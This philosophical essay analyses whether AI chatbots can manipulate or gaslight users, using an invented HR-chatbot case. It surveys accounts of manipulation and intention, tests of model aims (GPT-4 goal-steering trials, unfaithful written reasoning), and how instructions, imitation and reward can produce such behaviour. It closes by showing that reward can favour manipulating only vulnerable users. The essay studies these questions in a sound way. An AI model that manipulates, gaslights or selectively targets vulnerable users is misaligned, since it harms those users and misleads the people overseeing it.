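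Requiring manipulation to be covert causes a separate problem, because the employee can see that the chatbot is appealing to her guilt. The philosopher Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes a similar example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, from Moti Gorin, Adams openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to start drinking again, so that she will lose a promotion to him.

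Susser and colleagues reply that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may often be true, but it doesn't describe Mike, who thinks Janice *should* feel guilty and has no reason to hide anything. It would also be strange if Adams could avoid the charge of manipulation by being frank about what he was doing. Covertness does clearly separate manipulation from coercion, and Klenk admits that the two are hard to separate without it. But Janice could still have gone to New York, so she wasn't coerced, and it seems better to look for another boundary than to say that her father didn't manipulate her.

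### Accounts that look at the influence

Barnhill's own definition specifies an effect on the target but not what the influencer must intend. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she "falls short of ideals" for them, in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. For example, a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. If the employee is entitled to her holiday and her manager is responsible for finding cover, guilt strong enough to make her give up the holiday seems excessive.

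Allen Wood also defines manipulation by the kind of influence it is. Susser and colleagues group his account with those on which manipulation bypasses a person's rational deliberation. Wood prefers a definition that doesn't make manipulation automatically wrong. He thinks we should first identify objective facts about a situation and then argue about whether they give us reasons to condemn it. This approach is useful when assessing chatbots because it lets us establish that a message worked by provoking guilt before we decide whether anybody deserves blame for it.

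Pepp and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why such an account is attractive. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it does something the engineer didn't expect and shows users in the United States far-right videos calling for insurrection, paired with gun advertisements. Some users like the videos while others are disgusted but can't look away, and both groups keep watching and clicking.

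People usually justify saying that an algorithm manipulated someone by treating the people behind it as the real manipulators, but here those people had no plan to manipulate users. If we still want to say that the algorithm manipulated at least the users who were disgusted, we seem to need an account of manipulation that doesn't mention intentions.

Under these accounts, far too many things may count as manipulation. Suppose Jane sees a streak of mud and mistakes it for a crack. The mud has given her a false belief, and perhaps a needless worry, but it hasn't manipulated her. Or suppose Daniel, three months sober, has recently left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank heavily. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reasoning and affected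 his desires, yet nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him.

We can't solve this by requiring the manipulator to be a person. That would exclude the mud but not the stranger, who is a person with plenty of intentions, none of them about Daniel.

### Why the influence is there

Pepp and colleagues also propose that a feature or behaviour is manipulative only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and exists partly because of this tendency. Biologists explain hearts similarly. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but animals have them because they pump blood.

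The mud fails the condition because it would be there whether or not people took it for a crack. If a repair seller had painted the streak to look like a crack, its tendency to mislead people would explain why it was there, but there would also be an ordinary human manipulator. The stranger's face also fails, because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. The Instagram algorithm, however, shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen. Its training rewarded exactly that, and the engineer's ignorance doesn't change this explanation.

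Whether a chatbot's reply is manipulative depends on how the chatbot came to produce it. Suppose the employer had the HR chatbot trained to reduce the number of holidays taken in August, and the training made a reply more likely whenever employees withdrew their requests after reading it. If replies that provoke guilt became more likely because they led employees to withdraw their requests, the August message is manipulative, even if nobody at the company ever thought about guilt. But if the chatbot only reports staff shortages to everyone who asks for time off, and this employee happens to feel bad about them, her guilt does not help explain why the chatbot sent the message.

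The case is harder if the chatbot learned the phrase "let them down" from real managers' emails in its training text. Some of those managers probably used the phrase because it works, so its effect on readers is part of the explanation for why the chatbot uses it. The condition as stated doesn't specify how direct the explanation has to be. It seems sensible to require that the effect explain why this system produces the phrase, not just why people once wrote it. Otherwise, a parrot that had learned a guilt trip from its owner would count as manipulating visitors.

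Different features of one reply can have different explanations. ChatGPT's claim that Eric Adams was still mayor looks like the result of old information and a missing search. Nothing suggests that it made the claim because such claims make people doubt themselves. Its confident tone may have a different explanation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the suggestion that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because an authoritative tone fooled the people who rated their answers. If that is right, the tone could be manipulative even though the false claim was just a mistake. Only evidence about the training could show whether it is right.

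The condition deals well with accidents, but it doesn't clarify what it means to bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, but candidates wear it because it makes a good impression anyway. This seems to meet the condition, although few people would call it manipulative. The same goes for a chatbot's friendly manner, if training encouraged it because people trust friendly answers more than they should. It is probably best to accept that much of a chatbot's polish is slightly manipulative in this sense and to save serious complaints for cases where more depends on the user's decision, such as whether to stop taking a medicine.

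### Three things to say about machines

*Manipulative Machines* (2022), the longer paper by Pepp and colleagues, considers three options. One is that our present concept of manipulation already covers machines. The claim that an algorithm manipulates its users would then be literally true, which is also the position taken in the Cardiff post. Anyone who takes this option must hold that intention was never part of the concept, and that philosophers mistook a common feature of manipulators for a necessary one. That mistake is believable, since until recently almost everything that manipulated people also had aims. But the same concept has to apply to people, so a man who has fallen into the habit of sulking because it gets results would be manipulating his family whatever he intended. Joan's example makes that easier to accept.

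Another option is to treat talk of machines manipulating people as loose but useful. On this view, machines don't strictly speaking manipulate anybody, but they do things similar enough to deserve the same attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar proposal by Sven Nyholm, who speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. Defenders of this view can keep the requirement of an intention, but they must explain why the similarity matters. This is easy in the HR case, because the employee loses her holiday in the same way whether or not anything intended it. The risk is that a company could answer a complaint by pointing out that, strictly speaking, no manipulation took place.

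Finally, we could accept that manipulation, as we now understand it, requires an intention, and revise the concept to include machines. We would then have to justify the change by showing how the new concept would be useful. Pepp and colleagues want a concept that directs attention to the precautions companies take before they release an algorithm. The main drawback, as with the amended definition of gaslighting, is that many people will still hear an accusation of scheming.

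Ordinary speech doesn't settle which option is correct. People say that algorithms manipulate them, but they also say that a car doesn't want to start, and they may not mean either literally. Someone judging a case can often avoid choosing between the options by stating the complaint exactly. For example, "The chatbot's messages made employees feel unreasonably guilty, and training favoured those messages because they had that effect" is a serious charge under all three options.

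Another approach avoids calling the machine a manipulator. The encyclopedia suggests tracing the problem to designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative interactions with users. Manipulation would still depend on someone's state of mind, but the requirement would be easier to meet. Oddly, if a careful company and a careless one released identical chatbots, only the careless company's would be manipulative, even though users would have the same conversations with both. The designers' care seems more relevant to blame than to what happened to the users.

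In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk instead distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. On this view, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can make such injustices possible. The employee could then have been manipulated into giving up her holiday even if neither the chatbot nor anyone at the company was manipulative. But we would have to show that an injustice explains her decision, not merely that a machine influenced it.

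### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, offers another account that doesn't depend on intentions, the "indifference view". It defines manipulation as influence that is directed at a goal and whose means aren't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the target. Revealing reasons means helping someone see the reasons for or against doing something and act on them. This can involve emotion, so the view doesn't limit honest influence to dry argument.

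The goal can be a function rather than anyone's intention. Some websites make a subscription easy to start and very hard to cancel. That design has the function of keeping customers locked in, even if it grew out of many small decisions and no one person planned it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), another of Klenk's posts, treats YouTube's recommendations the same way. The system optimises for keeping people on the site, so we can say metaphorically that it wants them to stay.

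So far this resembles Pepp and colleagues' account, but the two differ on whether manipulation has to damage anyone's reasoning. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk calls this manipulation even though the voters reasoned well, because the politician chose the arguments only for their effect.

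That paper, which calls manipulation "negligent" influence, turns this idea into two counterfactual tests. The first is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the chosen one had not revealed reasons. The second is whether any method she chose would have revealed reasons. An influencer who fails either test is manipulating. The politician fails because she would have dropped the good arguments for anything that won more votes. A marketer can pass without caring about the goals of everyone who sees his poster, provided he wants it to influence people by showing them the real benefits of a medicine.

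Suppose an accurate chart of the team's workload leads to more withdrawn requests than guilt does, so the employer's chatbot sends the chart. The employee studies it, decides that September would be better for her too, and changes her dates. On the account by Pepp and colleagues, she has probably not been manipulated, but on Klenk's account she has, because the chatbot would have sent her anything that worked. She seems to have little to complain about, since she received good reasons and responded to them. But her employer should still worry about the chatbot, because it will go back to guilt as soon as guilt works better. Klenk's account therefore seems more useful for identifying untrustworthy systems than for identifying users who have been wronged.

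Klenk acknowledges that the view may classify too much generative AI as manipulative. If training rewards whatever people approve of, then perhaps every reply counts, including the helpful ones. But when raters prefer an answer because it sets out the evidence clearly, the model produces such answers partly because they reveal reasons. And a system that is supposed to inform people may do it badly, like an honest teacher who gives a poor argument. ChatGPT's mistake about the mayor could be a failure of this kind. So the view doesn't imply that all chatbots are manipulative, but applying it to any one of them requires a lot of information about its training.

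It is also strange to call a chatbot indifferent, because we normally call someone indifferent when she could have cared and didn't. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes manipulators this way, as people who don't care whether their methods help their victims understand the situation, and compares them to bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense. A chatbot that can't care about anything can't be indifferent in the way these people are.

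*Rethinking Manipulation* avoids the problem because its wording concerns what explains the influence, not what the influencer feels. The question doesn't arise for a thermostat, because its function isn't to influence people. A recommendation system does have that function, and the aim of revealing reasons plays no part in its choices. We can call this indifference, but the word then loses the criticism it usually carries. A manager who doesn't care whether his message is fair has let his employee down, but a chatbot hasn't let its user down, although the people who could have trained it differently may have.

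### A checklist of four dimensions

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition. They describe four dimensions along which definitions of AI manipulation vary, and which can serve as a checklist:

1. *Incentives:* would influencing people in this way have earned the system more reward in training?
2. *Intent:* can we understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective?
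3. *Covertness:* how far are people unaware of the way the system is trying to change them?
4. *Harm:* does the influence leave them worse off?

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows a system's decisions, its rewards, and the variables that connect them. For the HR chatbot, a path might run from the message to the employee's guilt, to her withdrawn request, to the reward. Such a path would give the system an incentive to affect her guilt. Rewarding a system over a longer period can create more of these paths. A recommendation system that maximises its total reward over many months may have an incentive to change what users like, because it can then keep them watching more easily.

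It isn't always clear what belongs in the diagram, though, and in 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied the method to language models. An incentive also doesn't guarantee manipulation, because a system may never learn to make users feel guilty even if doing so would be rewarded. A model can also manipulate without the incentive, for example by copying a manipulative character from a novel. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole training set-up, including the data, and not just the objective.

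Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to distinguish behaviour that systematically serves an objective from behaviour that happens by chance, without implying anything about consciousness or moral status. Researchers disagree about which formal test of intent to use, and most tests require information about what the system predicts and values, which is hard to extract from a language model. Without a requirement of intent, however, a covert, harmful and well-rewarded reply would count as manipulation even if the system produced it only once, while trying out replies at random.

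Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. Janice is a counterexample, because she knew what her father was doing and gave in without being forced. Covertness is therefore better as a warning sign than as a requirement. Even as a warning sign, it requires us to decide what must be hidden. For example, the employee can read every word of the August message but may not know that her employer rewarded the system for withdrawn requests. Asking users what they noticed is also unreliable, since a question about whether a system tried to influence them can prompt them to say that it did.

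Harm is the hardest of the four to assess without making a value judgement. Some of what people call manipulation doesn't leave its target worse off, such as a cafeteria putting the salad at eye level. Some changes in a person are also harmless, such as learning something new from a news service. A common approach is to compare what happened to the person with what would have happened without the system, but the result depends on what would have replaced the system. The employee lost a week off in August if we compare the chatbot with an online form that approves any request within her allowance, but she lost nothing if we compare it with a manager who would have refused her outright.

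## Testing whether a language model has intentions

People who say that a chatbot can't gaslight anyone usually assume that chatbots have no intentions. As stated, this assumption is too vague to test. When an HR chatbot tells an employee that she must have misremembered an approval, it might intend to communicate something to her, to misinform her, to make her give up her holiday, or to make her distrust her memory. Only the last is the aim of Abramson's gaslighter, and evidence for one intention isn't evidence for the others.

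### Arguments that nobody is there to intend anything

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, denies that chatbots are communicative agents. The argument starts from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that someone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that her words are true, that it is right for her to say them, and that she is sincere. A listener can challenge any of these claims. Monti thinks a chatbot can't back them up because it has no experience of the world to check them against, no place in a society of equals, and no inner life to be sincere about. Monti also argues that a chatbot can't revise the rules it works under. If its developer bans a word, the chatbot can't use the word, dispute the ban and change the rule.

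The point about rules seems weaker than the point about experience. A chatbot will write a decent criticism of its developer's policies if a user asks. Monti could reply that this criticism doesn't come from reflection, but then the argument rests entirely on the claim about inner life.

Even if Monti is right, chatbots might still have aims. Habermas contrasts communicative action, which seeks understanding, with strategic action, which picks effective means to an end. Gregory acts strategically when he tells Paula that the lamps are steady, because he isn't seeking an understanding with her. A system could fall short of Monti's standard and still aim at a user's self-doubt, much as a chess program pursues checkmate without communicating anything. Monti's argument does threaten Kirk-Giannini's first condition, that the speaker intentionally communicates a claim. Monti also doesn't infer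 that chatbots are harmless, since they affect the language in which people interpret their own needs and wants, and users have no comparable influence on the chatbots.

Other papers apply Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to chatbots. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that there can be "bullshit without bullshitter", because any process that rewards statements for sounding convincing, regardless of their accuracy, qualifies. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. This is a stronger claim because a human bullshitter aims to influence his listeners' opinions while pretending only to inform them. *Machine Bullshit* also describes a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which a speaker uses to mislead people about his motives, and "soft" bullshit, which is only indifferent to truth.

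ChatGPT's claim that Eric Adams was still mayor can fairly be called soft bullshit, which requires no intention. Hard bullshit does require one, but not the intention to damage someone's self-trust that Abramson requires. Hard bullshit is also difficult to establish. *Machine Bullshit* proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure indifference to truth. To show indifference, researchers have to compare a model's statements with something inside it that tracks the truth. Counting false statements isn't enough, because an honest speaker with bad information also makes them. A model that contains something that tracks the truth already has part of what it needs to have beliefs.

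Frankfurt's notion also covers only some of what chatbots write. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that nobody expects an apology to track the truth the way an assertion should. If the HR chatbot writes that it is sorry for any confusion and then repeats its denial, the problem with the apology isn't indifference to truth. The paper suggests that we could widen the notion to include indifference to whether an apology succeeds as an apology.

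On the role-play view, a model plays characters whose apparent aims are not its own. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two co-authors explained this view in a 2023 paper with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot tells the user it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. A person who did this would be cheating, but the model had never settled on an object. Monti cites similar findings from researchers who gave language models psychological tests and repeatedly failed to find one consistent set of values. Some researchers now prefer to think of a model as a mixture of perspectives that different contexts bring out.

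If a user asks ChatGPT to play Gregory, the husband in *Gaslight*, the character wants to drive his wife mad, but nobody would conclude that ChatGPT does. This distinction between the character's aims and the performer's is less useful when the listener doesn't know that there is a role. An actor who phones a stranger, pretending to be a bank official, and steals her savings can't plead that only the character wanted the money. And if a model plays the same character in every conversation, it is hard to see how the character's aims would differ from the model's.

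### Intention as a pattern in behaviour

On a functional view, a state is an intention because of the part it plays in producing behaviour, not how it feels or what it is made of. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that an agent produces its outputs for reasons. For example, a firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, and it would choose another if its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock may reliably block a pipe because it happens to be the right size, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

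Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein have argued that some AI agents built around language models have beliefs and desires. If they are right, the conditions Kirk-Giannini wrote for human speakers might apply to some machines without the amendments that the case of the HR chatbot seemed to require.

The functional view may be too broad, since many simple devices adapt to something. One reply is to treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates systems on eight dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. A video recommendation system scores high on goal-directedness but very low on reflexivity and embodiment.

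Crook doesn't profile a chatbot, but the dimensions help show what a plan like Gregory's requires. Gregory coordinates his actions over weeks, which takes temporal coherence. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh can't do that, but one that keeps notes on a user for months might. Crook also argues that people fail to notice when a recommendation system works against them because it lacks the signs by which they recognise agents, such as a body and self-propelled movement. People seem more likely to make the opposite mistake with chatbots, since a fluent first-person reply looks as if someone meant it.

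### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal definition

Suppose an employee tells an HR chatbot that it approved her holiday. The chatbot could pass her message to a manager, but instead it tells her that she must be misremembering. She comes to doubt her memory and drops her claim. Did the chatbot intend her to doubt her memory?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, would start with a causal model. This consists of variables, equations for how they affect one another, the probabilities that the agent assigns to different situations, and a number for how much it values each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that thing. The definition works as follows:

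1. Calculate how good the chosen action is for the agent, on its own estimates.
2. Hold the result in question fixed, as it would be after that action, and switch to an alternative action.
3. If the alternative is now at least as good, the agent intended to affect that result. If it takes several results held fixed together to achieve this, the agent intended to affect each of them, as long as none is superfluous.
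4. The agent intended a particular outcome if it considered that outcome possible and valued it at least as highly as any other it considered possible.

The third step allows for mixed motives. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. If he wants both dead, he would plant it even if Rufus were going to die anyway, so we can detect his intention to kill Rufus only by supposing that both would die anyway. If he wants only Rufus dead, Sibella's death is superfluous, and he doesn't intend it.

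Two hypothetical employers score their chatbots differently. One gives its chatbot ten points whenever an employee drops a claim and takes off one point for contradicting her. The other cares only about speed, so it gives five points for the denial, which requires no checking, and three for passing the message on. The table shows what each chatbot would score.

| What earns points | Blame her memory | Pass her message to a manager | Pass it on, with her self-doubt guaranteed |
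|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped claims | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Quick replies | 5 | 3 | 3 |

In the top row, the system does better by passing the message on once the employee's self-doubt is guaranteed, so it intended her to doubt her memory. In the bottom row, it would still blame her memory, so her doubt is a side effect. She would read the same words in both cases.

The points represent what the system values, which may differ from what its training rewarded. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that learned to play the video game CoinRun in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level. Its training had rewarded it for collecting coins, but it had never intended to get one.

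The answer also depends on how we draw the model, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. In the top row, the employee drops her claim because she doubts her memory. But she may instead believe the denial, and that belief may lead her both to drop the claim and to doubt her memory. Guaranteeing the doubt then wouldn't help the system, because passing the message on wouldn't make her believe the denial. On this model, the system intended to make her believe something false but not to make her distrust herself. That would meet McDonald's definition of gaslighting but not Abramson's.

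The choice between the models depends on how well the employee remembers the approval. If she remembers it vividly, she can hardly accept the denial without first doubting her memory, so the reply works partly by making her doubt it. If she only half remembers it, she may accept the denial without thinking much about her memory.

### Ashton's criteria from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes the law as a starting point. An agent directly intends a result if:

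1. it could have acted differently;
2. it can observe or infer the result;
3. it foresees that its action can cause the result;
4. either it aims at the result, or it had other actions available that it could foresee were less likely to cause it.

An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from a great distance and expects to miss still intends to hit the target. An agent also intends any step necessary for something else it intends, so a system that intended to get employees to drop their claims, and could do so only by making them doubt themselves, would intend the self-doubt too.

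The second half of the fourth criterion is too broad. A doctor who tells a patient that her memory is failing could have kept quiet, and silence would have been less likely to make the patient distrust herself. On this criterion, the doctor directly intends the patient's self-distrust. Ashton defends the criterion by saying it reflects how courts infer that a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head meant to hurt that person. But that inference is good because the man has no other plausible purpose, whereas the doctor has an obvious one. Carroll and colleagues restate the criterion to require that the result benefit the system. This version gives a better answer about the doctor and separates the two employers' chatbots in the same way as the table.

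The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. A man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, though he gains nothing from them. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds this category to the kind of definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer. The chatbot whose only goal is quick replies could therefore obliquely intend the employee's self-doubt, if it predicted that the doubt would almost certainly follow. Some algorithms make no such predictions, so they cannot obliquely intend their side effects.

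Ashton expects algorithms to do more harm through side effects than through harmful aims, so oblique intent may well be the more useful category for courts. But it doesn't satisfy an intentionalist account of gaslighting, which requires an aim.

### Changing what the reply achieves

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They imagine a mouse on an icy square, with another square on each side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse heads right. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns of the change, it will head left.

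To test the HR chatbot in this way, the employer could send a copy of the log to every employee who disputes a decision. Telling employees they have misremembered would then no longer get them to drop their claims. If the chatbot is given this information and stops blaming their memories, the effect on the employees was part of the reason for its replies. If it continues as before, it probably wasn't aiming at that effect.

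The difficult part is "learns of this". If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will carry on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most systems trained by rewards don't adapt either, because they stop learning when training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore usually count the training process, rather than the finished system, as the agent. This fits well with Pepp and colleagues' view that we should look at why a behaviour exists. A language model is harder to classify than a thermostat because it can also adapt within a conversation when told that circumstances have changed.

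### What tests on language models have found

Ward and colleagues test for intentions by looking at how a model adapts. They change a prompt so that it guarantees some result, then check whether the model's reply changes in a meaningful way. If it does, they take this as evidence that the model intended the result. Unlike the other tests, this one doesn't require them to know what the model believes or values. But they have to assume that the model adapts almost optimally to changes, which they admit is uncertain for language models.

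Ward and colleagues' definition also corrects the last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. A video recommendation system may do best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, even though it can't put anyone to sleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by counting only results that the agent believes it can influence.

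In one trial, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was instructed to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that it was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and had no such intention for "apple". The aim was trivial and came from the prompt, but it was still an aim to affect what a user does.

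Another trial shows how the test can mislead. A user gave GPT-4 instructions in French for making the explosive C-4, and it translated them. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. On a naive reading, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

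A test for gaslighting could go wrong in the same way. If the employee in the prompt already doubts her memory, the chatbot might reply more gently because she sounds upset, not because it has achieved its goal. Testers would need several wordings, including some in which she is equally upset about something else.

In a further trial, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of getting a user to say "banana", told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it followed this plan, moving on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". The trial shows that a model can plan an effect on a user, but not that models do so unprompted, because both the goal and the request to reason came from the researchers.

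Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always include everything that affected the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the company's own models, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So if a chatbot's reasoning doesn't mention making the user doubt themselves, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot didn't have this aim. Reasoning that does state the aim is better evidence that it did, especially if the reply changes when testers edit the aim out.

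These results make it hard to claim that language models never pursue effects on users in any sense, but they give no reason to think that ChatGPT was trying to make Gurko doubt their own mind. GPT-4 is also an old model, so finding out about a current system would require repeating the trials on it.

### The model, the character and the company

The aim in the banana trial came from the prompt, so deleting the instruction would remove it. It belongs at most to the character GPT-4 was playing. To find out whether an aim belongs to the model itself, testers could stage the same dispute with the model as an HR assistant, a travel agent and a tutor, and again with no assigned role. If the model blames the user's memory in every version, but only when this gets the user to back down, the aim is probably the model's. If only the HR assistant does so, testers should first check its instructions.

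Companies have ordinary human intentions because people run them. An employer that instructs its chatbot to question employees' memories so that they drop their claims is using the chatbot to gaslight them, whether or not the chatbot has intentions.

But a company doesn't necessarily share its system's intention. The employer that rewards dropped claims may not know that its chatbot gets them by making people doubt themselves. Ashton suggests that an algorithm's intent could be useful, though not conclusive, evidence of its owner's state of mind. Ashton also describes *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trades between algorithms at roughly 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. That approach works less well for a language model, whose developers may never have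 thought about the kind of reply that caused the trouble.

### Which verdicts depend on the answer

Abramson's and Spear's definitions of gaslighting, and Stark's definition of manipulative gaslighting, require that the system aimed to undermine the user. Any accusation that likens a chatbot to Gregory also depends on that aim. McDonald's definition requires only an intention to misrepresent, and Kirk-Giannini's original definition requires only an intention to communicate. Manipulation, as defined by Baron and by Susser and colleagues, requires an aim to influence what someone does or decides. GPT-4 had something like that aim when it steered the user towards "banana", although it wasn't exploiting any weakness.

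The amended version of Kirk-Giannini's definition doesn't depend on whether a language model has intentions. Neither do the accounts of manipulation by Pepp and colleagues and by Klenk, although applying them requires evidence about why the system behaves as it does. Whatever the chatbot's aims, the employee is harmed, and her employer has a duty to let her check the log.

Someone who has only a transcript can't run any of these tests, so the sensible course is to record the system's intention as unknown, withhold any verdict that requires an intention, and look for an explanation for its behavior in its training and the product around it.

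## Tracing the behaviour to training and product design

The HR chatbot that denied approving an employee's holiday and blamed her memory may have guessed because it had no access to the log. Her employer may have instructed it to dispute claims like hers. It may have copied the way people write in such disputes, or its training may have rewarded similar replies.

More than one of these explanations can apply, but each requires a different fix. Giving the chatbot access to the log won't help if the employer told it to dispute everything. The explanation also affects whether a reply counts as manipulative, since Pepp and colleagues apply that term only if the reply occurs partly because it tends to bypass people's reasoning.

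### Plain error

Error is the easiest explanation to check, because testers can give the system the information it lacked and ask again. If the HR chatbot confirms the approval once it can read the log, missing information explains the false denial. ChatGPT corrected its mistake about the mayor of New York once it had the missing information.

The direction of the mistakes can also help identify their cause. A chatbot that guesses about approvals should sometimes invent them as well as deny real ones. If an auditor reads a few hundred disputes and finds that nearly every mistake saves the employer money, the mistakes may have a cause other than guessing. But a chatbot that answers "no" whenever it can't find a record would also make one-sided mistakes, so the auditor should check for that first.

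An error doesn't occur because of its effect on anyone. The employee's self-doubt results from the denial and doesn't cause it. But if her employer notices that false denials reduce the number of holidays and decides not to fix the error, the denials continue partly because of their effect on employees.

Missing information may also explain why the chatbot said "I never approved this" but not why it added "you must be misremembering", since it could have offered to ask a manager instead. Testers need to explain the second statement separately.

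### Instructions from the deployer

Testers can check whether the deployer's standing instructions are responsible by running the same conversation with and without them, many times each because a chatbot's replies vary. If the chatbot blames the employee's memory in 60 of 100 runs with the instructions and in 2 of 100 without them, the instructions are the main cause. Deleting one line at a time will usually show which line matters.

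Whether the reply occurs because of its influence on the recipient depends on why the employer wrote the instruction. An employer who writes "suggest that they have misremembered, so that they drop the matter" wants that influence. But the instruction "be firm, and do not speculate about errors in our records" might produce the same replies even if the employer was thinking only about legal risk.

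A deployer may also pick instructions by trial and error. Suppose the employer tries five versions on different groups of staff and keeps the one that leads to the fewest disputes. If that version reduces disputes by making people doubt themselves, that effect explains why the employer kept it, even if nobody at the company knows how it works.

Models can gaslight when somebody sets them up to do it. *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?*, a 2024 paper, measured how far models' replies would encourage reactions such as self-doubt and self-blame. The researchers turned three openly available models into gaslighters, both by prompting them and by training them further. A model could pass a general test of harmfulness and still gaslight. Further safety training made the models more resistant. Because the researchers set out to make the models gaslight, the results don't show how often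 a chatbot does this to an ordinary user.

### Imitation of human text

Training text contains many quarrels, break-ups and customer complaints, in which people often tell each other that they are misremembering. A chatbot could learn to say this by imitation. Developers can check by testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. If a checkpoint from before any training on rewards blames users' memories about as often as the current model does, imitation is the likely source.

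The comparison needs care, because reward can change how common an imitated behaviour is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model trained on example answers with the same model after reinforcement learning (training on rewards). The earlier checkpoint helped to predict which worrying behaviours the later one would show, but their frequency could change dramatically. Finding the phrase in an early checkpoint therefore shows where it came from, but doesn't explain how common it is now.

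The report also gives a formula for this change under a widely used training method, in which the model tries several replies to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. In each round, the push that a behaviour receives is proportional to

π × A

where π is the share of replies that contain the behaviour and A is how far those replies beat the average. Blaming the user's memory in one reply out of a hundred, with an advantage of 0.4, gets the same push as doing so in ten out of a hundred with an advantage of 0.04. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first and then faster. If the model never produces it, π is zero and reward has nothing to work on.

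Chatbots often learn guilt trips through imitation, and reward determines how often they use them. If imitation alone explains a guilt trip, its influence on the chatbot's own users is not part of the reason it occurs.

### Why reward can favour targeting a few users

Training on user ratings may not discourage manipulation, even though most users would presumably dislike a manipulative chatbot. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users give honest replies an average rating of 0.6. The 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable to manipulative replies rate them 1.0, and everybody else rates them 0.1.

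| The chatbot's policy | Rating from the vulnerable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Always manipulative | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| Manipulative only to the vulnerable | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.608 |

A chatbot's ratings would fall sharply if it manipulated every user, but manipulating only selected users would earn it higher ratings than honesty would. Training that optimises only for reward therefore favours selective manipulation. The company would hardly notice, since the average rating would rise by less than one point in a hundred.

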